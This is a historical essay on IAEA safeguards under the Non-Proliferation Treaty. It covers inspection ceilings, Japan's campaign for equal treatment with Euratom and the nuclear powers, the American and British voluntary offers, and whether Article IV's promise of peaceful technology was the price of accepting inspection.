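The ceiling hardly limits inspection of the plutonium plant, where 949 man-days would let the IAEA keep two inspectors every day of the year and have more than 200 man-days left. Kratzer expected that plants of commercial size would be open to continuous inspection. For the reactor, 50 man-days would allow two inspectors to make a two-day visit each month. Under the 1965 rules, inspectors could come at any time to a reactor with more than 60 effective kilograms, and one loaded with 80 tonnes of 3 per cent uranium has 72 even before it has made any plutonium. The new formula was a real reduction in inspection for countries whose nuclear industry consisted mainly of power stations.

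The square root also allows less inspection time per kilogram at larger plants. If throughput rises from 1,000 to 4,000 kilograms, the ceiling on inspection time only doubles, while a 1 per cent measurement error grows from 10 kilograms to 40. More inspection time would not remove an error caused by the tank, but it would let inspectors check the tank's calibration more often.

The IAEA does not have to inspect up to the ceilings. Paragraph 78 requires it to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and under paragraph 81 a country with a reliable accounting system can expect fewer. The IAEA may pool the allowance for all plants of one type in a country. In a country with ten reactors, it has 500 man-days and can spend more of them on a reactor that worries it, although the state can ask for consultations if it thinks inspections are too concentrated on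 particular plants. Imai wondered whether the committee would have written these paragraphs differently with more time.

### What inspectors could not find

These calculations cover only material the state has declared. If a government built a secret reactor, fuelled it with uranium from its own mines and separated the plutonium in a secret plant, every declared material balance could still be correct. Häfele's group had considered a hidden outlet inside a declared plant and argued that the stolen material would still have to leave the building, but this argument does not apply to a building inspectors don't know about.

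Two other provisions made a secret fuel cycle easier to hide. Safeguards did not apply to mining or ore processing (paragraph 33). The full procedures began only when the material was pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, although the state had to report imports and exports of less refined uranium unless they were for non-nuclear uses. Ungerer counted this as a benefit for developing countries whose only nuclear industry was mining, but it also meant that the IAEA did not keep a full account of how much uranium a country had mined. The model agreement also left the exact deadline for supplying a new plant's design to the subsidiary arrangements, requiring only that the state supply it before any nuclear material entered the plant.

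The IAEA did have some legal power to look further. Paragraph 2 gives it the right and duty to ensure that safeguards cover *all* material in a state's peaceful activities, not only the material the state declares. If it considers its information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection in other places (paragraph 73), but it needs the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the board or to arbitration, and in an urgent case the board can call on the state to act at once (paragraphs 18 and 77). But the inspectors first needed a reason to ask, and routine visits to strategic points were unlikely to give them one. Imai thought that safeguards should "detect and thereby deter" and were different from internationally sponsored spying. On that view, inspectors were not responsible for searching for hidden plants.

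Inspectors in Iraq missed secret work in buildings next to ones they visited, according to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. Doubts about the system arose long before this failure. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in 1981, some Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors publicly questioned the safeguards. A detailed study of the model agreement's negotiating history was finished in 1984, but the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency kept it confidential until 1996, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997).

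### How intrusive was it for its time?

Inside any one plant, the model agreement gave inspectors less access than the earlier American and Euratom rules, which allowed them into all places at all times. Ozga points out that the IAEA's own statute used the same language as the Euratom treaty. Euratom also required reports from the mine onwards and made no exemption for small quantities. Under the model agreement, a state could have up to a kilogram of plutonium and several tonnes of natural uranium exempted from safeguards (paragraph 37).

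The partial test ban of 1963, by comparison, had no inspectors, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Their first agreements to limit missiles, signed in 1972, relied on satellites and other means operated from outside the other side's territory. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 let its members inspect any place in Antarctica at any time, but there were no factories there to inspect. Kelly wrote that nations had never before accepted a code of control so detailed or so ambitious. He was praising his own committee, and his country did not have to accept the code, but it is hard to name an earlier code that matched it. Dozens of governments were agreeing to let foreign officials measure the contents of privately owned plants, including plants built without foreign help.

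The inspections that non-nuclear states accepted were broad but carefully limited. Ungerer, whose government had been among the most worried, wrote that the new provisions had largely dispelled the industrial countries' fears. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977 Between Japan* (1978) repeats the model agreement's clauses on minimum information, commercial secrets, strategic points and consent to inspectors almost word for word. It also commits Japan to run its own national inspection system, whose findings the IAEA would verify, much as it did with Euratom's.

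## How far was the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states reduced?

The model agreement of 1971 limited what inspectors could see in a Japanese or West German plant, but a plant in the United States did not have to admit them at all. Non-nuclear governments often complained both that the treaty allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and that the civil nuclear industries of those five avoided the cost and exposure of inspection. Inspecting American power stations would not have removed any warheads, so the nuclear powers could try to answer the complaint about industry without giving up anything military.

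Japan pursued that complaint for most of a decade, and its Foreign Ministry has since opened many of its files.

### Japan's demand of 1967

*Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime*, Takeda's study of Japanese Foreign Ministry files, lists the ministry's aims in December 1966 as nuclear disarmament, security for non-nuclear states, a treaty of limited duration and some provision for international safeguards. The ministry was not yet asking for equal inspection. On 26 August 1967, two days after the superpowers submitted drafts with Article III blank, its Scientific Affairs Division proposed that every party accept safeguards, including the nuclear powers.

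Japan had no seat in Geneva, so on 9 September Tokyo told its embassy in Moscow to put the idea to the Soviet government. Japan also made the case to the Americans. This was late, because the drafts of Article III already required only non-nuclear states to accept inspection.

Japanese companies planned to build power stations and fuel plants in the 1970s. Their association, the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, set up a committee on the treaty in July 1967 and a subcommittee on inspection. In October the subcommittee concluded that inspections should be impartial, should not disturb peaceful work and should not vary from one inspector to another. These worries were about how inspectors would behave, and they would have remained even if American plants had also been open to inspection.

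Foster and the Japanese foreign minister, Takeo Miki, had agreed to hold a meeting of experts, which took place in Tokyo on 1 and 2 November. Beforehand, Miki's ministry brought together officials, researchers and executives from companies such as Toshiba. It told the Japanese participants to favour the treaty without committing Japan to anything, and to insist on the country's supply of uranium and its use of plutonium. The minutes, nearly 100 pages long, show that the two allies disagreed widely.

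Industry representatives said that the IAEA's existing rules did not necessarily protect industrial secrets. The Americans replied that they saw no obstacle to the running of the plants, which did not address the concern about secrets. The Japanese also disliked the flexibility of the rules, since inspectors might examine more in one country than in another, but the Americans thought this flexibility prevented a problem. The Americans wanted to improve safeguards gradually under the treaty, while the Japanese wanted a thorough review first, because the rules would now apply to a country's whole nuclear programme. Japan got something close to this review when the IAEA's committee wrote new rules in 1970 and 1971.

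### The American and British offers

American officials had been preparing a reply to the inequality complaint since the spring. In March 1967 Fisher sent Rusk a draft memorandum for the president, which suggested telling the allies "at a propitious time" that the United States might invite the IAEA to inspect American civil plants. The aim was to calm fears of industrial espionage and interference with industry. Congressional leaders had reacted favourably when first consulted.

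On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance", once safeguards applied under the treaty. He said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that "we are unwilling to accept ourselves". The offer covered private as well as government plants, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Nuclear Treaty Appeals*. Two days later a British minister told the House of Commons that Britain would offer similar access, with exclusions "for national security reasons only".

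According to the State Department's history of the offer in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, negotiators had tried and failed to write inspection of the nuclear powers into the treaty, and by late 1967 the issue had become a serious obstacle for the industrial countries. A voluntary offer also met the security objection that Lord Chalfont had raised in 1966, because Britain would decide for itself what to keep closed to inspectors.

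Under Johnson's wording, inspectors would enter American plants only after they had begun work in the non-nuclear states. The Soviet Union refused to do the same "under any circumstances", according to *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, a 1980 account by Goldschmidt, the French chairman of the IAEA's board.

### From equality with Washington to equality with Euratom

Euratom gave Japan another standard of comparison. Miki and Willy Brandt had agreed that their experts should meet, though Japanese officials doubted the value of the talks and sent fairly junior people. The experts met in Tokyo from 13 to 15 March 1968. The Japanese said that Euratom's safeguards were less strict than the IAEA's, and the West Germans denied it. The Geneva committee ended its session on the second day of the talks, so the more useful part of the agenda was how to negotiate with the IAEA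 afterwards.

In 1969 Japan again demanded equality with the nuclear powers, and the United States strongly resisted, according to declassified diplomatic documents described in The Japan Times. Johnson's offer had been public for more than a year, so Tokyo presumably wanted a binding obligation rather than a voluntary one. Japan then asked instead for the same treatment as Euratom. This more modest request was easier to win because the IAEA could grant it without asking a nuclear power to accept any new duty.

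That October the Foreign Ministry's disarmament office listed the Japanese requests that had been included in the treaty. According to Takeda's summary, the list included the promise to negotiate on disarmament, the protection of peaceful nuclear energy and the conferences to review the treaty, but not inspection of the nuclear powers.

Japan signed the treaty on 3 February 1970. Takeda dates the signature to March, but the Foreign Ministry's papers give the February date, and Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 17 February that the government had signed. Signing before the treaty took effect in March let Japan postpone ratification, as Euratom's members were doing. A country that joined later would have to sign and ratify at once.

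The government published its conditions the same day. The JAEA's *我が国の取組み* ("Japan's Efforts"), a Japanese-language history by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, prints the full statement. The conditions on inspection were these:

- Japan's safeguards agreement must not put it at a real disadvantage compared with other parties, whether they negotiated with the IAEA alone or as a group. The government would take full account of this before ratifying.
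- Inspection should be simple, concentrate on strategic points, protect industrial secrets and rely as far as possible on each country's own controls.
- Non-nuclear states should not bear an unfair share of the cost.
- The new safeguards should replace those under Japan's separate agreements with the United States, Britain and Canada.

In its statement, the Japanese government praised the American and British offers as a supplement to the treaty and said that Japan had the greatest interest in seeing them honoured. It hoped that the other nuclear powers would do the same. The government thus tied the start of ratification to equality with Euratom, not to the opening of American plants.

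### Japan's own inspectors

Japan's talks with the IAEA began in 1972. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975) explains that both sides called them preliminary because formal talks would have started the eighteen months that Article III allows for bringing an agreement into force. Preliminary talks let Japan see the terms before it committed to anything.

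In November 1973, seven months after Euratom signed its agreement, the IAEA accepted in principle that Japan would have the same method and amount of inspection as Euratom. In return, Japan had to organise a national system to account for its nuclear material. Moscow's charge of self-inspection was unfair to Euratom but would have been true of Japan, since the inspectors would be officials of the government under inspection.

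The final text, the IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, requires Japan's system to include independent verification of the material as well as bookkeeping. The agreement's preamble mentions Japanese inspectors and penalties. The IAEA verifies the system's findings much as it does Euratom's, but it must also make "full use" of the Japanese system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Each side pays its own expenses, except that the IAEA pays for any extra measurement or sampling its inspectors request. The agreement also suspends the older IAEA safeguards attached to Japan's supply agreements, as requested in the 1970 statement.

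The concessions caused some discomfort inside the IAEA. Ryukichi Imai, who was advising Japan's Foreign Ministry, reported in February 1974 that Dwight Porter, the American representative in Vienna, had told the Japanese that the agency was making special efforts to hold down objections from its safeguards department. Imai also reported that David Fischer, who led the IAEA's team, had warned of substantial consequences if Japan failed to ratify after receiving so much. Porter and Fischer wanted Japan to ratify quickly, so they had reason to make the concessions sound large. But the safeguards department was the most likely place to find people who thought the terms too generous.

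### Uranium and the vote of 1976

In August 1974 the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* set out the debate in a table. Industry, which had been very worried about inspectors in 1967, now favoured ratification because it wanted international cooperation and a secure supply of fuel. Academics such as Reikichi Nozawa of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, rather than industry, now made the argument about industrial secrets. Nozawa also said that Japan would get its fuel whether it ratified or not.

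The ministry replied that the IAEA already inspected almost all of Japan's nuclear material under the supply agreements, and that the new rules were simpler and protected secrets better. This was a strong argument, because staying out of the treaty would have kept the older rules in place without ending the inequality with American industry. By 1975 the ministry also counted the American and British offers as progress towards equal treatment, although neither had yet led to an inspection.

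Fuel supply was another reason for Japan to ratify. Japan bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States. Since 1971, American contracts had allowed Washington to end supplies that conflicted with its duties under the treaty, and a side letter confirmed this for Japan. The ministry wanted to remove this uncertainty about supply. The legal case for a cutoff looks weak, because Article III only requires that exported material be under safeguards, and nearly all of Japan's already was.

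*The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) found that after India's nuclear test in May 1974, American officials tried to convince Japan that its access to fuel depended on ratifying the treaty. They also had to undo a secret message from President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger, who had let Tokyo know that they did not want Japan to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's intentions. Publicly, Washington had been asking Japan to ratify. In 1973 Japan refused to include a promise of early ratification in a joint statement with Nixon, according to documents reported in The Japan Times, partly to avoid upsetting members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party who wanted nuclear weapons.

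O'Mahoney calls American leverage crucial but not the only consideration, and he thinks Japan's main concern was the supply of civil nuclear energy. The ministry's papers support this, though they also mention Japan's reputation and the wish to end suspicion that it wanted the bomb. Japanese officials had reason to stress fuel to sceptical politicians, who could accept this practical argument without liking the treaty.

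Miki became prime minister in December 1974 and announced the next month that he would seek ratification. By then few of his opponents were talking about inspectors. Most of the resistance inside his party concerned Japan's security, including the American guarantee and the policy of keeping nuclear weapons off Japanese territory. Officials who visited the Seirankai, a conservative faction, found they did not need to explain the treaty in detail. The government submitted the treaty to the Diet in April 1975 but had to carry it over to the next session.

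Japan's lower house approved the treaty in April 1976 and the upper house in May. The foreign affairs committee of each house passed a resolution asking the government to set up the domestic inspection system quickly and secure the supply of fuel. The country ratified the treaty on 8 June 1976. The safeguards agreement took effect on 2 December 1977, six days before the eighteen-month deadline.

### What the IAEA inspected in the nuclear-weapon states

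Accepting the American and British voluntary offers in full would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, because the two countries had about as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear states together. Every member of the agency contributes to that budget, so non-nuclear states such as Japan and West Germany would have helped pay to inspect American and British plants.

Australia led a group that proposed a compromise in the Safeguards Committee of 1970–71. Under it, the IAEA would fully inspect only those American and British plants that had advanced designs or were sensitive in international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany, which had complained most, endorsed it and so accepted that routine inspectors would never visit most American plants.

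The American agreement took effect on 9 December 1980, and the United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 plants. The IAEA chooses which of these to inspect and follows the same procedures as in a non-nuclear state. But the United States decides which plants are on the list, and it can remove a plant, or move nuclear material out of it, for military reasons. Inspectors in the United States check only that no material has left without the required notice, whereas in Japan they check that nobody has diverted material to weapons.

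In early 1981 the IAEA chose two power reactors and one fuel factory in the United States to inspect, and about every two years it replaced them with others. Under a separate protocol, further fuel factories had to supply design information and accounts of their nuclear material but were not routinely inspected. By the end of 1984 every American company that made fuel for power reactors had been through one of these procedures. *Safeguards implementation at US facilities during 1986 and 1987* reports that the two reactors under inspection in 1986 were in New Jersey and at Turkey Point in Florida, and attributes the rotation to the IAEA's shortage of staff and money.

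Three other nuclear powers later made their own offers and gave much the same reason, that their example would encourage others to accept safeguards. *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (von Baeckmann, 1988) compares the first four agreements and how the agency used them in 1986.

| State | Agreement in force | What the state opened | Plants inspected in 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | August 1978 | Everything without national security significance | A centrifuge enrichment plant, a store for used fuel and a plutonium store |
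| United States | December 1980 | Everything without direct national security significance | Two power reactors and a fuel factory |
| France | September 1981 | Material that France designates | A store for used fuel at a reprocessing plant |
| Soviet Union | June 1985 | Power stations and research reactors on a Soviet list | One power reactor and one research reactor |
| China | 1989 | Plants that China designates | None; no agreement yet |

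These nine plants took about 900 man-days of inspection in 1986, compared with about 7,400 in the non-nuclear states. Negotiators had suggested that the IAEA should spend between a fifth and a third of the effort needed to inspect the nuclear powers fully. Von Baeckmann, who advised the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote that the agency had never reached even a fifth.

The IAEA then selected no American plants from 1990 to 1993 because it lacked the money, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). Inspections resumed in 1994 at American expense, but mainly to check uranium and plutonium that the United States no longer needed for weapons. These inspections supported disarmament but did not reduce the disadvantage of a Japanese fuel company competing with American ones.

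### Did the offers remove the commercial disadvantage?

Goldschmidt thought the nuclear powers' offers to accept inspection were largely psychological. He compared these states to a traveller who can choose which of his suitcases the customs officers will open. The comparison suits the French and Soviet agreements better than the American one, under which the IAEA chose from a list of more than 200 facilities, though it could afford to inspect only three.

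Equal treatment in inspections mattered commercially to companies that made fuel, enriched uranium or reprocessed used fuel, because they sold to customers abroad and had processes to keep secret. For power reactors it was mostly a matter of principle, because a Japanese power company does not compete with one in Florida and the model agreement kept reactor inspections light.

The Australian compromise aimed inspection at these plants, and to some extent it worked. The IAEA inspected Britain's centrifuge plant under the same rules as the similar plants run by its West German and Dutch partners in a joint enrichment business. In the United States, IAEA inspectors could enter the halls of a new centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, unannounced between 1983 and 1985. This was the kind of exposure that West German and Japanese manufacturers had feared most. But the Energy Department cancelled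 the project in 1985. The older gaseous diffusion plants, which produced the enriched uranium that America sold to Japan and others, were still outside IAEA safeguards in the mid-1990s, when Washington was working to include them.

French reprocessing also kept an advantage. In 1986 the IAEA inspected a French pond where used fuel awaited reprocessing, while Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai was under full safeguards. Inspectors later checked plutonium in France and Britain because some customers' contracts required it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013). The agency also inspected an enrichment plant in China because Russia required this as a condition of supplying it. In these cases, a customer or supplier obtained more inspection than the voluntary offer had led to.

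An American fuel factory had inspectors for about two years, while a Japanese one had them for as long as it handled uranium. The offers therefore left most of the difference in cost and exposure in place. Even so, the disadvantage was small by the late 1970s, mainly because the model agreement limited inspection everywhere and Japan had obtained the same terms as Euratom. Japan went on to build more than fifty power reactors under inspection. Inspection may still have cost the industry something, but it did not cause the damage that the industry's association had feared in 1967.

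The offers had more effect on diplomacy. Von Baeckmann had "no doubt" that they helped some countries accept inspection, and the State Department's history calls them "instrumental". Both had an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the public welcome that Japan and West Germany gave the offers when they signed. Japan's later actions are weaker evidence of the offers' importance. In 1972 the United States told the IAEA that it would accept inspection on the understanding that Japan and West Germany did so too. Japan had waited for Euratom's terms before ratifying, but it ratified four and a half years before an inspector chose an American plant. A promise seems to have been enough, because it allowed the government to tell the Diet that the nuclear powers were running some of the same risks.

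Some governments still want more inspection in the nuclear-weapon states. At the IAEA's board in June 2013, one governor urged those states to open more of their enrichment and reprocessing plants to inspectors, as the treaty's review conference had recommended in 2010. Cost remains the main obstacle. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States estimated that inspecting all nuclear material at some 875 sites in the five nuclear-weapon states and in India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year, more than four times what the IAEA then needed for all its work. The agency's policy under Mohamed ElBaradei, its director general until 2009, was to add inspections in nuclear-weapon states only for a specific benefit or if a member state paid. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk, most non-nuclear states cared far more about disarmament than about unequal inspection.

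## Was access to peaceful technology the price of inspection?

Japan's Foreign Ministry defended ratification partly as a way to secure the country's nuclear fuel. Many accounts of the treaty apply the same reasoning to every non-nuclear state, holding that governments accepted inspection in return for the peaceful nuclear technology that advanced countries promised in Article IV. Whether that promise explains why they accepted inspection depends on who asked for it and what technology they could have obtained without the treaty.

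### How Article IV was written

The first paragraph of Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II. In the second, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and have the right to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses further, especially in non-nuclear states that have joined the treaty.

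The American and Soviet drafts of 1965 had no article on peaceful nuclear energy. According to Timerbaev's *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), the superpowers added one to their drafts of 24 August 1967 to meet the wishes of non-nuclear states, Mexico in particular. It was then a single paragraph that recognised the rights to use nuclear energy and to exchange information about it, but did not require any state to supply anything.

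Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, asked for more on 19 September. The Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967) records his argument that non-nuclear states were giving up for ever some experiments they could otherwise have carried out, so it was only fair that they should receive, "in return as their authentic right", any scientific benefits of those experiments. He proposed that advanced states should have a "duty to contribute", according to their ability, to nuclear industry elsewhere. A separate article would have obliged the nuclear-weapon states to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions.

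Castañeda wanted to establish the duty in principle and did not claim that it would be enforceable. He called it "imperfect and general" and said that its practical effect would depend on the will of the nuclear powers. The phrase "according to their ability" allowed for legal obstacles, because private owners held patents on much of the technology.

The superpowers accepted a weaker version of Mexico's proposal. A State Department telegram to the American mission at NATO contains a revised article in which advanced states "shall also cooperate in contributing" to peaceful uses. The revision kept Mexico's separate paragraph and its reference to the territories of non-nuclear states but dropped the word "duty". This wording went into the draft of 18 January 1968.

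Nigeria and Italy thought the right to take part in the exchange was still too weak. Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who sat on the committee, writes in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) that Nigeria's delegate called this right meaningless unless someone else was obliged to take part, since participation required "a dialogue and not a monologue". The delegate twice proposed that parties should "undertake to facilitate" the exchange.

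Italy wanted nuclear fuel, and on 1 August 1967 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, suggested that the nuclear-weapon states regularly transfer some of their fissionable material to non-nuclear states and that a United Nations fund support nuclear projects. The committee praised the plan but never seriously examined it. In February 1968 Italy asked instead for a guaranteed right to obtain nuclear materials and equipment. The Americans replied to both countries that the existing text covered their concerns.

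The Americans gave way that spring at the UN General Assembly, where they needed votes. Alfonso García Robles, who represented Mexico there, recalled in *Report of the Representative of Mexico* (1968), written for his government two days after the vote, that the Latin American countries gave the superpowers a joint paper on 16 May. By 31 May the superpowers had accepted two of its six suggestions almost word for word and three others in part. He estimated that the improvements won the treaty at least twenty more votes than its sponsors had first expected.

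| Words in Article IV | Who pressed for them | When they entered the text |
|---|---|---|
| "Inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy | Non-nuclear states generally | 24 August 1967 |
| Advanced states "shall also co-operate in contributing" | Mexico, which had wanted a "duty" | 18 January 1968 |
| All parties "undertake to facilitate" the exchange | Nigeria | 31 May 1968 |
| The exchange includes "equipment" and "materials" | Italy | 31 May 1968 |
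| "Due consideration" for developing areas | Chile | 31 May 1968 |

Glenn Seaborg, whose Atomic Energy Commission would have to provide much of the assistance, complained that the "ransom" for the non-nuclear states' signatures was getting out of control. But the United States had not taken on much of a burden. Seaborg told a Senate committee that states would have to cooperate only as far as they were in a position to, and that they might expect something in return.

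### What the bargain thesis claims

In 1965 the General Assembly asked for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations". Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes an early list of aims for the treaty, from a conference at Notre Dame, that puts shared peaceful technology next to international inspection. So the idea of a package is as old as the negotiations. "Grand bargain" seems to be a later label, and it is unclear who first used it. In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama described "the basic bargain" as disarmament and peaceful energy in exchange for not acquiring weapons, and did not list inspection as part of it.

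NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes, says the most popular view is that the treaty rests equally on three pillars: peaceful technology, controls against proliferation, and disarmament. The notes question this view, pointing out that Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister whose UN resolutions led to the treaty, rejected demands to compensate states for giving up the bomb.

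The claim about inspection is narrower than any of these, and it needs all four of the following to be true:

1. Non-nuclear states wanted nuclear technology from other countries.
2. They would not have had it without the treaty.
3. Inspection was the condition for getting it.
4. They accepted inspection for that reason.

### Two different prices

Non-nuclear states certainly cared about peaceful technology. But Walker (2020), head of the Foreign Office's arms control research unit, drawing on British files, wrote that the negotiators had given Article IV, which covers that technology, relatively little attention. According to Walker, the hardest issues for Britain were nuclear sharing in NATO and the role of IAEA safeguards.

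In the committee's public debates, by contrast, delegations discussed Article IV almost as often as safeguards. The United Nations' *Subject index to annex III of the report of the Conference* (1968) lists the meetings at which each delegation discussed each article between February 1967 and March 1968. All 17 delegations spoke about Article IV. Counted once per delegation per meeting, Article IV has 58 entries and safeguards 61.

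The speeches show that non-nuclear states wanted Article IV, and the small number of British memoranda about it does not contradict this. Britain already had the technology, so its diplomats had little reason to worry about a right to it. Shaker also reports unanimous agreement that the treaty should not hamper access to peaceful nuclear energy, so officials would have had little dispute to write about. The thin British files suggest that the nuclear powers did not consider Article IV a major concession.

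But the non-nuclear states wanted different things. According to Goldschmidt, the most advanced demanded complete freedom of action at every stage of the nuclear industry, from mining uranium to producing energy, while the least advanced demanded a pledge of help.

West Germany, Japan and Italy, all in the advanced group, were already building reactors and wanted to be sure that nobody could use the treaty to stop them from enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Willy Brandt had made unhindered peaceful use one of his tests for the treaty, and he told the Bundestag that West Germany's future as a modern industrial state depended on such use. Goldschmidt summed up the result by saying that the treaty forbade a nuclear explosion and allowed everything else, including plants able to produce the material for one.

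West Germany acted on this reading. Goldschmidt writes that it had promised its allies in 1954 not to make plutonium or enrich uranium above 2.1 per cent, and that its government believed Article IV cancelled those limits. In the week the treaty took effect, it signed an agreement with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium by centrifuge through the joint business now called Urenco. It also started up a pilot plutonium plant that year. None of its allies objected.

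The freedom to develop peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV required suppliers only not to interfere, and it protected industries that already existed. The clause in Article III that protects economic development is a similar promise. For countries with such industries, the link between the two articles limited inspection rather than giving them something in return for accepting it.

Mexico, Nigeria and Chile wanted equipment, training and money, and had little for inspectors to see. Even in 1979, Shaker wrote, a great many countries had not begun to develop any nuclear skills, and most of those had no research reactor. Inspection places almost no burden on a country without nuclear plants, so the states that asked for the most help gave up the least by admitting inspectors. The states that gave up the most mainly asked for freedom from interference.

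### Could they have had it without the treaty?

In the 1960s, a country that wanted a reactor could usually buy one without a non-proliferation treaty. Atoms for Peace had been running for more than a decade, and West Germany and Japan had gained most of what they learned from abroad through it. As Goldschmidt notes, countries were used to accepting controls only in return for assistance, and Article III went well beyond that.

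States that refused to join the treaty could still buy nuclear technology. Shaker found that only two developing countries, India and Pakistan, had nuclear power stations in operation by 1972. India had American finance and Pakistan had Canadian finance, and neither country has ever signed the treaty. Brazil, which did not join until 1998, arranged to get enrichment technology from West Germany after West Germany had ratified the treaty.

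American officials did not intend to reserve technology for members. At Senate hearings in 1969, a senator asked Secretary of State William Rogers whether the treaty distinguished between signatories and non-signatories in nuclear cooperation. Rogers did not think so, and Adrian Fisher added only that cooperation with members might be greater or readier. The Soviet delegate in Geneva had likewise said that members would enjoy more confidence, but had not ruled out cooperation with others.

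Pakistan tried to change this at a conference of non-nuclear states in Geneva in September 1968. It proposed that advanced countries deny nuclear help to any state unless it had signed the treaty, renounced nuclear weapons in some other binding way or accepted safeguards. The proposal was presumably aimed at India, whose delegate objected that developing countries had never before asked for limits on technical assistance to one another. The conference removed the restriction and passed a resolution about places for students and scientists. Seven years later, at the first conference to review the treaty, developing countries were still asking for better terms for members.

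Fuel is the best evidence for the thesis that states accepted inspection in exchange for peaceful technology. Most power reactors of the time used enriched uranium, and the United States dominated the supply outside the Soviet bloc. Its three plants could provide 17.1 million separative work units a year, according to Shaker, a unit that measures the effort needed to concentrate uranium-235. The British plant could provide 400,000 and the French one at most 300,000. A country that depended on American fuel, as Japan did, had to take seriously the possibility of losing it.

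Even so, other supplies of enriched uranium appeared, and they depended little on treaty membership. In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to enrich uranium for a power reactor in France, which had refused to sign the treaty. France then built a much larger enrichment plant at Tricastin in partnership with Belgium, Italy, Iran and Spain, and expected it to reach 10.8 million units a year by 1981. Spain was not a member of the treaty either.

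### Was inspection the condition?

The export rule in Article III made inspection a condition of supply, which is the strongest textual evidence that states accepted inspection in return for peaceful technology. But the rule also covers buyers outside the treaty, and for years suppliers interpreted it in a way that favoured those buyers.

According to Timerbaev, the common understanding at first was that a buyer outside the treaty had to accept inspection only of the imported material and what came from it. India, Pakistan and Israel could therefore import nuclear goods and keep inspectors out of their other plants. A country that joined the treaty had to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. A government in 1970 that wanted foreign technology with as little inspection as possible would have done better to stay out of the treaty.

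Suppliers were slow to remove this advantage. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear material, but the main suppliers as a group adopted the same rule only in 1992–93. Some exporters, including China, still did not apply it. The bargain thesis therefore describes the 1990s, when a country needed comprehensive inspection to buy a reactor from most sellers, better than it describes the years when states decided whether to accept Article III.

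Article IV does not make inspection a condition either. Paragraph 1 requires that parties' exercise of their right conform to Articles I and II, which ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but does not mention Article III. Paragraph 2 has no such requirement.

### Did they accept inspection for that reason?

The order of events only partly supports the idea that non-nuclear states accepted inspection in exchange for peaceful technology. The superpowers' August 1967 draft included the right to peaceful nuclear energy but left Article III blank. *Current NPT Issues*, an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency memorandum for Dean Rusk, reports that the Americans were still pressing their allies for views on the inspection clause a month later. That clause was settled in January 1968. Non-nuclear states won the promises to facilitate exchange and to include equipment and materials only at the end of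 May. So Article IV did not emerge from a trade over the wording of Article III, though the late promises could still have influenced whether non-nuclear states signed.

Most of what the negotiators said at the time suggests that non-nuclear states wanted peaceful technology in return for renouncing nuclear explosives, rather than for accepting inspection. Mexico, the most active sponsor of Article IV, did not make its consent to inspection conditional on access to technology. Castañeda asked for technology in return for renouncing nuclear explosives, and later in the same speech he treated inspection as a separate matter on which Mexico would be flexible. Mexico had already accepted IAEA safeguards in the Latin American treaty of 1967, which Castañeda announced the Mexican Senate had just approved.

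García Robles did not treat technology as decisive for Mexico's signature either. He advised his government not to sign in 1968 unless the Soviet Union first signed a protocol protecting members of the Latin American treaty from nuclear threats. Mexico signed that July anyway. He also warned that many governments had said, when voting for the treaty in the General Assembly, that their votes did not commit them to joining.

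The idea that states accepted inspection in return for peaceful technology fits the industrial states better. Goldschmidt wrote that West Germany, Japan and Italy found any further restriction, such as inspection, unacceptable unless they had the same civil freedoms and benefits as the nuclear powers. His account is consistent with Brandt's speech and with Japan's insistence on being free to use plutonium.

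Article IV was thus probably necessary for these three governments to accept inspection, but it was clearly not enough. The treaty already contained it in 1968, and they still held back ratification until they had won their terms on inspection.

### What the advanced countries delivered

At the 1968 conference, non-nuclear states tried to make Article IV more specific. Switzerland wanted access to secret technology, especially for enriching uranium. After negotiation, the delegates only invited the nuclear-weapon states to tell the IAEA from time to time whether they might declassify some of it. The conference also asked the IAEA to consider a fund of special fissionable material.

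Shaker saw no sign that the invitation influenced the nuclear powers. In October 1970 the United States signalled that it might share its enrichment method with Western Europe, Canada, Australia and Japan, but he attributed this to the rival centrifuge project of West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands. The offers went to countries that could develop the technology themselves.

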